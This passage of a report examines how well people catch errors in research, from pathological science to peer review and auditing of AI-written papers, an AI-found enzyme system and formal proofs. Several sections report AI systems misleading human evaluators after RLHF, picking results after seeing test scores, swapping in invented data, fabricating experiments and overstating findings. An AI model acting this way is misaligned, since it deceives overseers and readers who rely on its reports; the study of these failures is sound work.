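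In February 2012 the team announced two possible faults. Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012) reports that one would have made the neutrinos seem slower and the other faster. By June, OPERA and three other experiments at Gran Sasso had all measured speeds consistent with that of light, and CERN attributed the anomaly to the fibre-optic timing system in an update to its original announcement (CERN, 2011). Several members of the team had declined to sign the first paper, and two of OPERA's leaders resigned over the affair.

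OPERA's mistake misled far fewer people than Schön's papers did, largely because the team had endorsed much less. It said it had searched hard for an error, and left open whether neutrinos could travel faster than light. That caution was easier because the result contradicted relativity. The biologists in Dunbar's study similarly blamed the method for most of their surprising results. But a result that agrees with a prediction gives nobody a reason to check the equipment, so if the same fault had made an abnormal speed look normal, it might never have been found.

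### Langmuir's marks of pathological science

Langmuir thought that honest mistakes like N-rays had much in common. He listed six symptoms of what he called pathological science, in which wishful thinking and barely perceptible effects lead people to fool themselves. The table applies these symptoms to the cases above and to Jocelyn Bell's pulsars, which were real.

| Symptom | N-rays | Polywater | Schön | OPERA | Pulsars |
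|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A barely detectable cause, whose strength makes no difference to the effect | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| An effect close to the limit of detection, or one that takes many measurements to see | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Claims of great accuracy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fantastic theories contrary to experience | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Improvised excuses in reply to criticism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
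| Support that rises to about half of those involved, then fades away | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

N-rays have every symptom on Langmuir's list, as expected, since he drew it up with them in mind. For example, ten bricks that had supposedly stored N-rays from sunlight brightened a screen no more than one brick did. Schön's work has only two of the symptoms, but Langmuir did not intend the list for fraud.

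A reviewer who relied on the list might have approved Schön's work and stopped Bell's. Her signal was faint and disappeared for weeks, yet the team was soon timing the pulses to better than one part in a million, and it considered another civilisation as one possible explanation. Someone in Langmuir's audience made a similar objection about relativity, which drew support from tiny shifts in the apparent positions of stars near the Sun.

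Langmuir replied that he wouldn't rely on any single symptom and that time would settle the matter. When physicists first proposed that X-rays were waves, he said, the evidence called for an open mind, but within three or four years they were measuring the wavelengths precisely. The evidence for N-rays never improved in that way. This is a reasonable way to judge a field in retrospect, but it doesn't help someone who has to accept or reject a paper this week. The last symptom on the list can also be seen only in hindsight.

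In *Second Opinions on 'Pathological Science'*, readers of Physics Today thought Langmuir's symptoms of pathological science could help scientists choose which experiments to examine more carefully. But they objected to condemning an experiment on the symptoms alone, since acceptable work can have them too. Langmuir also took his examples mostly from claims he already considered false, so they don't show how often true discoveries have the same symptoms.

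Of the features in this small table, improvised excuses best separate the false claims from the true one, although OPERA's false result had none. But scientists often have good reason to blame their equipment. When Ramsey and Haseman suspected the laboratory table, they pressed on it and saw the spark change, whereas Barnes blamed gas in the tube without checking.

### A test that could have gone the other way

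The accidental discoveries suggested five conditions for recognising a real result. These false results add a sixth condition, that someone who does not know the desired answer runs a test the claim could fail.

The test must be able to contradict the claim because the experiment itself may be faulty. OPERA's blind analysis kept the team's hopes from influencing the result but could not reveal a bad connection that affected every measurement, whereas comparing the result with other detectors could. Rousseau's test of sweat was also a good one because the spectrum might have looked nothing like polywater's.

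Blinding the tester matters most when the result depends on someone's judgement. Rousseau knew what he hoped to find, but a recorded spectrum is less open to imagination than a glimmer in a dark room. Deciding whether a paper's argument is convincing is probably more like looking for the glimmer than reading the spectrum.

Passing one blind test does not always show that a result is real, either. Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, claimed to identify substances, including undiscovered elements, from tiny delays in magnetism's effect on light passing through a liquid. In December 1930 a chemist gave him twelve numbered solutions, and he identified them all correctly. Wendell Latimer, a chemist at the University of California, then learned the method and used it to report a new form of hydrogen, but could never repeat the experiment afterwards. Other scientists came to reject the method.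 Allison is very unlikely to have guessed all twelve solutions by luck, and Langmuir could not explain how he did it. Allison may have picked up some clue, as Barnes did from seeing Hull's chair.

Someone choosing among finished papers can rarely run a test of this kind, and has usually read the desired answer in the abstract before seeing the evidence. They can still ask what result would have counted against the claim, and whether anyone who didn't know the expected answer looked for that result.

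## How well do people catch errors in machine-made research?

Long before AI agents wrote papers, psychologists measured how well people find rare faults and how far they trust a machine's advice. They knew the right answers in their experiments, so they could count participants' mistakes. Research on how experts judge AI-written work is newer, and much of it can only compare one opinion with another, because nobody knows which results are true.

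### Rare faults and confident machines

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see. People who rarely find a target become quicker to decide that a picture doesn't contain one.

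Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these errors were hasty slips, because the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted in harder searches, even when people could make corrections.

If reviewers of research behave like Wolfe's volunteers, they will miss a larger share of flaws as AI agents improve and flaws become rarer. They would still miss fewer in total, just as the volunteers, in a thousand pictures, would have overlooked 35 tools when tools were common and 3 when they were rare. But each remaining flaw would be more likely to get through, which matters a great deal if it is serious.

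Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions, makes checking harder still. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans on a standard scale of how suspicious the scans looked. Each scan came with a grade that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

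| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, misread more than half of the scans with wrong AI suggestions. Experience made a large difference to accuracy when the suggestions were wrong, but almost none when they were right. A hospital with a good AI system would therefore struggle to identify its most careful radiologists by how often they agreed with it. A research pipeline that stops asking people for approval when they nearly always give it has the same problem.

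Adding a person to an AI system can also make the outcome worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while creative tasks showed more benefit. Combining the two tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone did better.

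Selection is a decision task, so the pooled experiments are a reason not to assume that a person at the end of a pipeline improves its output. They also suggest that selection should help most in fields where people still judge better than the machine. But the experiments needed tasks that somebody could score, so they are weaker evidence about open research questions.

In the experiments so far, the machine had not learned from the people checking it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when it does. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The team trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer.

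After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, they had learned to invent or select supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. More time might have helped the evaluators, but a person selecting from hundreds of outputs is unlikely to have more than ten minutes for each.

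### What happened when code output doubled

More recent evidence comes from software companies, where people check AI's work every day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in accepted code changes. Ten months later, output per developer had roughly doubled, and AI was writing about 90% of the changes. The total number of changes had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

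The reviewers coped partly by checking less. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. The median human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, but nobody can tell afterwards.

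The company undid a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, although the earlier experiments suggested that there would be more faulty code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is probably the best evidence that people can check much less of a machine's work without obvious harm.

He and colleagues interpret this evidence cautiously. Counting undone changes misses defects that nobody has noticed, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also decided which changes to label as AI-written, and may have labeled safe ones more often. The evidence fits several explanations: human reviewers may never have caught many serious faults, automated reviewers may have taken over the job, or the harm may not have appeared yet.

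The reviewers were under pressure from the total volume of changes, but they do not seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written ones. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI received about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and 46% for the rest. Since comments fell for both, visible AI use can't be the whole explanation. Some developers may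 have used AI without leaving a trace, or reviewers may have become busier.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting mistakes in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. When the two psychologists compared their views in 2009, they found that they mostly agreed. Their article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel sure of an intuition when neither condition holds.

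Software reviewers meet these conditions fairly well, because broken code often fails within days and somebody complains. Reviewers of research papers may never learn whether the papers they accepted were right.

Reviewers of machine learning papers also disagree a great deal, even about work by people. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, in 2014 and 2021. In each, two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

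Yamada and colleagues report that in the 2021 results, a committee accepted 48% of the papers that the other committee had accepted and 17% of those it had rejected. If the other committee's decisions were correct, an acceptance would have a rough likelihood ratio of 2.8. Their AI reviewer accepted 83% of the papers that another conference had accepted and 45% of those it had rejected, a ratio of about 1.8. The comparison is loose because the two sets of papers differ, but it suggests that an acceptance from the more lenient AI reviewer would mean less. Neither ratio measures soundness, since two committees can agree and both be wrong.

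Experienced reviewers could also find the cues they use to judge papers less reliable when a machine wrote the paper. Clear prose, correct notation and a full set of control experiments used to take skill and effort, so they were some evidence that the researchers had been careful. An AI agent can produce all of these even for an experiment that went wrong.

### The paper that passed peer review

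In the best-known test of experts on AI research, the AI Scientist's developers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop that welcomed negative results, held at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. The system had produced 161 ideas, and 37 finished drafts for the ideas that the team pursued. The drafts came in three batches of 24, 7 and 6, and the team picked one from each batch using the criteria described earlier.

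Yamada and colleagues point out that the three papers would have existed without this selection, along with many worse ones. But the success rate depends on the selection. One of the three scored well enough for acceptance, and nobody knows how many of the other 34 drafts would have.

The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier account of the same test, adds that reviewers could decline to review papers that might be AI-generated, so those most suspicious of such work may not have taken part. The successful paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions, and the workshop accepted about 70%. The team then withdrew the paper, as agreed beforehand.

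The paper tested a penalty meant to help a neural network combine familiar pieces in new ways, and reported that the penalty did not help. When the team inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The experiment was therefore partly measuring memory instead of how well the network handled new examples. The reviewers raised other weaknesses but not this overlap.

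The text also misled at least one reviewer. The agent had applied the penalty to the network's embeddings, the numbers that represent its inputs, but the description could easily give the impression that the penalty acted on the hidden state, the network's running memory. The reviewer who gave the highest score summarised the method that way and called the idea interesting, so the praise was for a slightly different experiment from the one the agent had run.

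The reviewers did find real weaknesses that were visible in the text. They asked for an explanation of why the penalty should work, and for tests on other kinds of network and a wider range of tasks. In its own review, the team made the same criticisms. It also found errors in the citations, including one that credited a well-known type of network to the wrong people, and judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

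Yamada and colleagues say their system lacks "taste", which they describe as knowing "which strange result is a bug and which is a groundbreaking discovery". This is close to what this report means by recognition. But the workshop didn't test whether its reviewers had this ability, because they saw a tidy paper and none of the strange results along the way.

People who ran an earlier version of the system themselves found more errors. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports wrong or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts. One manuscript described an algorithm as energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, even though memory use had risen. Another did not cite existing papers on a method with the same name as its own. The evaluators knew their topics and what they had asked the system to do, so they could check the text against far more than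 a workshop reviewer could.

### Flaws that a finished paper hides

Luo and colleagues, whose AI auditor did much better with logs and code than with the paper alone, also studied how flaws get into papers. They gave two research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, an invented puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither could have seen the answers online. They then looked for four flaws: choosing convenient tests, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures, and picking the best result afterwards.

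The systems only sometimes favored datasets that would make their results look good. Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four datasets on a list, whatever they were. The AI Scientist chose evenly across difficulty groups when it had no information about earlier results. When the list included the best previous score for each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

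Neither system trained on the test data. However, both sometimes replaced the data they were given with a smaller or invented set, and the finished papers did not always mention it. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honest score could hardly exceed 80% or 70% respectively. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of its twenty runs. A reader who knew about the wrong labels would have seen immediately that something had gone wrong, but would otherwise have seen an excellent result. Penzias and Wilson similarly noticed the excess noise in their antenna because they knew how much to expect.

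The clearest flaw was selecting results after seeing their test scores. The team gave each system's selection step five candidate experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards.

For the audit, the team assembled 200 projects for each flaw, and half of them contained that flaw. They planted some flaws by hand because the systems seldom produced them.

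| Flaw | Auditor's accuracy with the paper alone | With logs and code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient choice of tests | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering choice of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Best result picked afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor cleared 56% of the clean projects and 53% of the flawed ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a project was clean. With the logs and code, it cleared 70% of the clean projects and 22% of the flawed ones, making it about 3.2 times as likely to clear a clean project as a flawed one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites newer figures from the same research, in which overall accuracy rose from 53.7% to 81.5%.

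No people took part in the audit, so it doesn't measure how well human experts would catch these flaws. It does show that the papers contained little evidence of them, which is a problem for any reader. A human expert might be more suspicious or ask for another experiment. But the auditor had instructions about which flaw to look for and could read every log, and a busy person would have neither advantage.

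### Ideas that looked better than they were

Someone selecting at an earlier stage has only an idea to judge. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked more than a hundred researchers in natural language processing to write or review research ideas. Reviewers who did not know whether a person or an AI had written each idea rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts'.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, a 2025 follow-up, tested such ideas by having people carry them out. The team randomly assigned an AI or human idea to each of 43 researchers, who each spent over a hundred hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored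 higher on many measures.

This study is one of the few that compare a selection with later outcomes, and its results are evidence against choosing ideas by first impressions. The experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, and more reviewers with the same tastes would probably have made the same mistake. However, the final evaluation was also subjective, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model.

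In a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose hypotheses about puzzles from scientists' own recent papers, then asked the scientists to rate them. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings. They were most willing to pursue hypotheses they considered likely to be true, and this mattered more than twice as much as novelty or feasibility. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Senior scientists were less willing than others to pursue an AI hypothesis, even when they rated its quality the same.

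Choosing probable hypotheses is sensible when experiments are expensive, but someone who mostly wants familiar ideas will tend to miss the surprising ones. This study shows which hypotheses scientists would choose, but nobody tested the hypotheses, so we can't tell whether those choices would be good.

Experts gave weak hypotheses low scores, whereas AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, so people would have to reject the weak ones. The correlation between the AI judges' ratings and the experts' never exceeded 0.35, and asking for more extreme scores made little difference. The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own.

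### Conferences where machines read first

Some conferences already use AI reviewers to decide which papers people read. At Agents4Science, which required AI to be the main author, three language models reviewed each of 253 complete submissions. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), human experts assessed only the 79 highest-scoring submissions, and the programme committee accepted 48 papers. If the models undervalued an important result in any of the other 174, no human reviewer could have noticed it.

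*AiraXiv* (2026) describes the 2025 International Conference on AI Scientists (ICAIS), which received papers by both people and machines. Three AI reviewers assessed each paper, and a human expert made the final decision. The experts accepted 31.7% of the 82 AI-generated papers and 50% of the 32 human-written ones, but with so few papers the gap could be due to chance. These rates also don't show whether the experts accepted the right papers, because nobody independently checked whether the papers were sound.

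In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) compare human and AI reviewers more directly. They gave six automated research systems the research problems from eight award-winning machine learning papers. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, of which 37 were long enough to review. The AI reviewers from ICAIS accepted ten, and three experienced human reviewers then judged each one.

The human reviewers were much harsher, with average ratings between "borderline reject" and "reject", and they reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The two kinds of reviewer broadly agreed about which papers were sounder, with a correlation of 0.77, but their overall ratings were only weakly related. People seem mainly to have applied a higher standard rather than ranked the papers completely differently, although ten papers are too few to be sure.

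Gaddipati and colleagues told the human reviewers that machines had written every paper in order to discourage generous readings, which may explain some of the harshness. The human reviewers also never saw the 27 papers that the AI reviewers had rejected, so they could not identify any good ones among them.

CycleResearcher runs no experiments, so any experimental results in its papers must be invented. Yet the human reviewers recorded fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate for any of the four systems they judged, and they rated its papers slightly higher than the rest. Some of those papers may not have reported experiments, since two of the eight original papers argued for a position. Apart from any such papers, experienced reviewers who were asked specifically about fabrication usually failed to notice that the experiments had never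 happened.

Human reviewers may still do better than AI reviewers, which can be very easy to fool. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents wrote papers about research they had not done, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some AI reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

Workload could erode the human advantage. Liu and colleagues model authors and reviewers who each adopt whichever habits benefit them most. As papers written mainly to win acceptance multiply, careful review takes more effort, so reviewers rely on superficial signs of quality. This rewards such papers further. In the model, a research community can settle into either careful or superficial reviewing, depending on where it starts. The numbers are illustrative, so the model is a warning about what could happen and doesn't show that it has.

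### Judges who had already worked on the question

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference. They were well placed to judge the work because they had just spent months on the same questions.

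The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature review and the engineering, as the agents had fixed their own technical problems and run hundreds of experiments. But the agents had abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, a reviewer, called this "a huge leap". Someone who had worked on the problem would know that there were many other signals to try.

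The agents' AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults. One complained of "hand-picked" traits, for example, as the human reviewer did. But they listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important, adding caveats instead of starting again. The experts often contributed more by recognizing which fault ruined the paper than by finding it.

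Reviewers could also see value in part of a failed paper. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. One agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. The reviewer thought this result might be interesting, although the paper as a whole deserved rejection.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think the papers were too poor for either to have changed the outcome. A repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures. The larger limitation, for what the study shows about selection, is that both papers were bad, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. The study therefore can't show how often such experts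 would recognise a good AI paper.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. But the papers were still hard to check. David Africa, who reviewed the paper about personas, found the writing so full of qualifications that it often obscured what the agent had done. Both agents also gave too much weight to their most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and they cited its verdict in their final reports.

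Other agents have exaggerated their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models' best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement, yet their write-ups overstated what they had done. Epoch AI could see the exaggeration because it had a human result for comparison. Someone choosing among write-ups on an unanswered question would have no such result, and might well pick the most exaggerated one.

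## What is left for people when AI agents notice the finding themselves?

In the accidental discoveries, a person noticed something odd before anyone had written about it. On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a discovery in which one of its Claude agents seems to have done the noticing. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a pattern in the DNA of phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and says that Claude found it with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

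### Who did what in the enzyme search

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use in many laboratory techniques. They wanted to automate the search because experts can notice oddities in protein sequences but can't read the billions of them in databases, which double in size every four years. Ordinary software finds relatives of known systems and sorts them by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities that those features don't cover.

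*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which a team gave AI agents a single instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, which Anthropic rounds to 950 agents, they collected about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

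An agent made the discovery while following a side line of inquiry. It was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, the agent counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had the same pattern and searched published papers for earlier descriptions. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but ART has none of the *cas* genes found beside CRISPR arrays.

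| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing reverse transcriptases as the target | Anthropic's researchers |
| Noticing the repeats | A Claude agent reading raw DNA |
| Scoring and narrowing the candidates | Claude agents |
| Choosing ART from the 19 reports | Apparently Anthropic's researchers |
| Further analysis | The researchers directed it, and Claude wrote and ran the code |
| Laboratory tests | Human scientists |

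The evidence that an agent noticed the repeats is fairly good. Yoon and colleagues have the session transcripts, and they traced the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. For most famous discoveries, the only evidence of what the discoverer noticed is their memories and a notebook.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its scientists' involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. That summary omits the choice of one report from 19 and a second phase in which, according to the paper, the human authors directed the analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more accurate when he wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

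The human choice was small when measured in bits, since picking one of 19 reports supplies at most 4.2 of the roughly 17.6 bits needed to single out one of 200,000 clusters. But this count leaves out the earlier, well-informed decision to look at reverse transcriptases. In Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks such systems are very good at grunt work when experts orchestrate them.

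The researchers were also in a better position than someone who approves or rejects finished papers, because they had only 19 reports to read, could go back to the DNA itself, and had a laboratory. Their tests showed that cells copy the array into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these RNAs accounted for up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. ART could have failed this test, since a meaningless stretch of DNA might well have produced no RNA. The result suggests that the virus uses the repeats for something, but the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs.

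### Is finding the pattern the easy part?

Several biologists thought "discovery" was too strong a word. Lucas Harrington wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Harrington wants AI companies to set a high standard for claiming discoveries now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI finds a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

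In Kuhn's terms, the agent recognised that something is there, but nobody yet knows what it is. Finding out what it is can take a long time, as the history of CRISPR shows. Japanese researchers described the odd repeated DNA sequences in 1987. Biologists first reported in 2005 that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, and experiments confirmed the immune function in 2007. The editing tool followed in 2012.

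The two parts can also occur together. A group led by Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, was searching for new systems when one set of proteins stood out because their genes contained regularly spaced repeats. The group went on to show that the repeats encode an RNA guide, according to MIT's McGovern Institute. It also used a protein language model to sort the proteins into families. Zhang read Anthropic's paper before publication and called the ART finding "genuinely intriguing".

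Harrington is probably right that a trained biologist would quickly spot the ART repeats if shown the right stretch of DNA. The hard part was finding that stretch, and MIT Technology Review accepts that cutting 200,000 candidates down to a few is legitimate scientific work. The discovery of penicillin was similar, since the effect was already familiar but somebody still had to stop at the right plate.

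The objection does limit what a person can endorse. A person with the sequence can confirm that the repeats exist, and the RNA data are good evidence that they matter to the virus, but nobody can yet vouch for ART as a way to edit genes. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results neither demonstrate editing nor explain the mechanism.

One success also can't show how reliably agents notice things. To estimate how often they raise false alarms, someone would have to follow up the other 18 reports in the same way. Estimating how often they miss something would be harder, because someone would have to search for oddities in the sequences the agents passed over.

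### Who saw it first?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already found the pattern. In 2022, the team came across the enzymes, which it nicknamed "jumbotrons", in unusually large phages called jumbo phages. Mestre told the New York Times that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published any of this. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, also told the newspaper that many people in the field know about these systems.

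The dispute sharpened because Mestre's team had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team cannot see them, and that it knew of no published work describing ART. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot demonstrate that it did. Recul reports that he finds it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He has stopped using Claude.

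Anthropic says it knew of no published description, and Mestre says his was unpublished, so both statements can be true. The remaining dispute is whether anything from his conversations reached the model. There is no public evidence that it did, but outsiders can't check either account because the training records and Mestre's drafts are private. If the two groups worked independently, ART is another case of multiple discovery, which Merton thought was normal.

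The agent could not have settled the question of priority with a literature search, which finds only published work. A specialist may know what colleagues are working on, what they tried and abandoned, and which results they consider too obvious to write up. A reviewer with Shipman's knowledge might have told Anthropic before the announcement that others had seen these systems. A human selector can still contribute this kind of knowledge, which helps in judging whether a finding is new but helps little in judging whether it is true.

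### What a proof checker settles

People have much less to judge when a test can select the results. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes how the company published the proof with a version in Lean, the proof-checking language. In November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no fewer. Andreas Maier explains the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

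A Lean user writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. The author's reputation and the elegance of the argument don't affect the result, and a flawed proof has almost no chance of passing.

The formal theorem may still differ from the one people had in mind. Lean's standard library, for example, defines 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, and defines 1 divided by 0 as 0. These conventions are convenient and cause no contradictions, but someone who forgets them can state and prove something unintended. A theorem can also be true only because no object satisfies all of its assumptions, and Lean will still accept it.

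For local smoothing, a reader has to check the details of the statement. The conjecture is, roughly, that a wave averaged over a short time is smoother by a definite amount than the wave at a single moment. A version with a smaller gain in smoothness, or for fewer dimensions, would be an easier theorem with a similar name.

The matrix result has two halves, which need different checks. The first is a faster method. It is an explicit procedure, so people can examine it directly, and outside researchers have since re-proved that it works. The second is the claim that no method can do better. This claim covers every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, so its meaning depends on how the formal statement defines an algorithm and counts operations. If the definition left out some legitimate kind of algorithm, the theorem would still be true but narrower than its headline suggests.

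Checking the definitions and the final statement is a far smaller task than refereeing a long proof, because they make up only a small part of it. They are also where optimisation pressure would act. An agent rewarded whenever Lean accepts its work gains nothing from a persuasive but invalid step, but it might gain from a statement that is slightly too weak. The person reading the statement is then the only check on that error.

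Lean also cannot show why a theorem matters. Mathematicians knew why local smoothing mattered long before the proof. They had posed the problem and worked out that a solution would also settle two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. They could therefore recognise the proof's importance at once, much as Penadés recognised Co-Scientist's answer. When an agent both proposes and proves a theorem, mathematicians have not spent decades working out why it would matter.

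The 9/4 result was less expected, since many researchers thought the exponent would be 2. Its practical value is uncertain, because the exponent describes what happens as matrices grow without limit, and earlier record-breaking methods were slower than ordinary ones at any size people use.

Mathematicians can be unsure how much a correct answer to a famous problem matters. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's agents solved a million-dollar problem in September 2026, and Scientific American then published an article questioning whether it was the problem that really mattered. The article did not dispute the solution but suggested that mathematicians might care more about a different result.

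### What a laboratory assay settles

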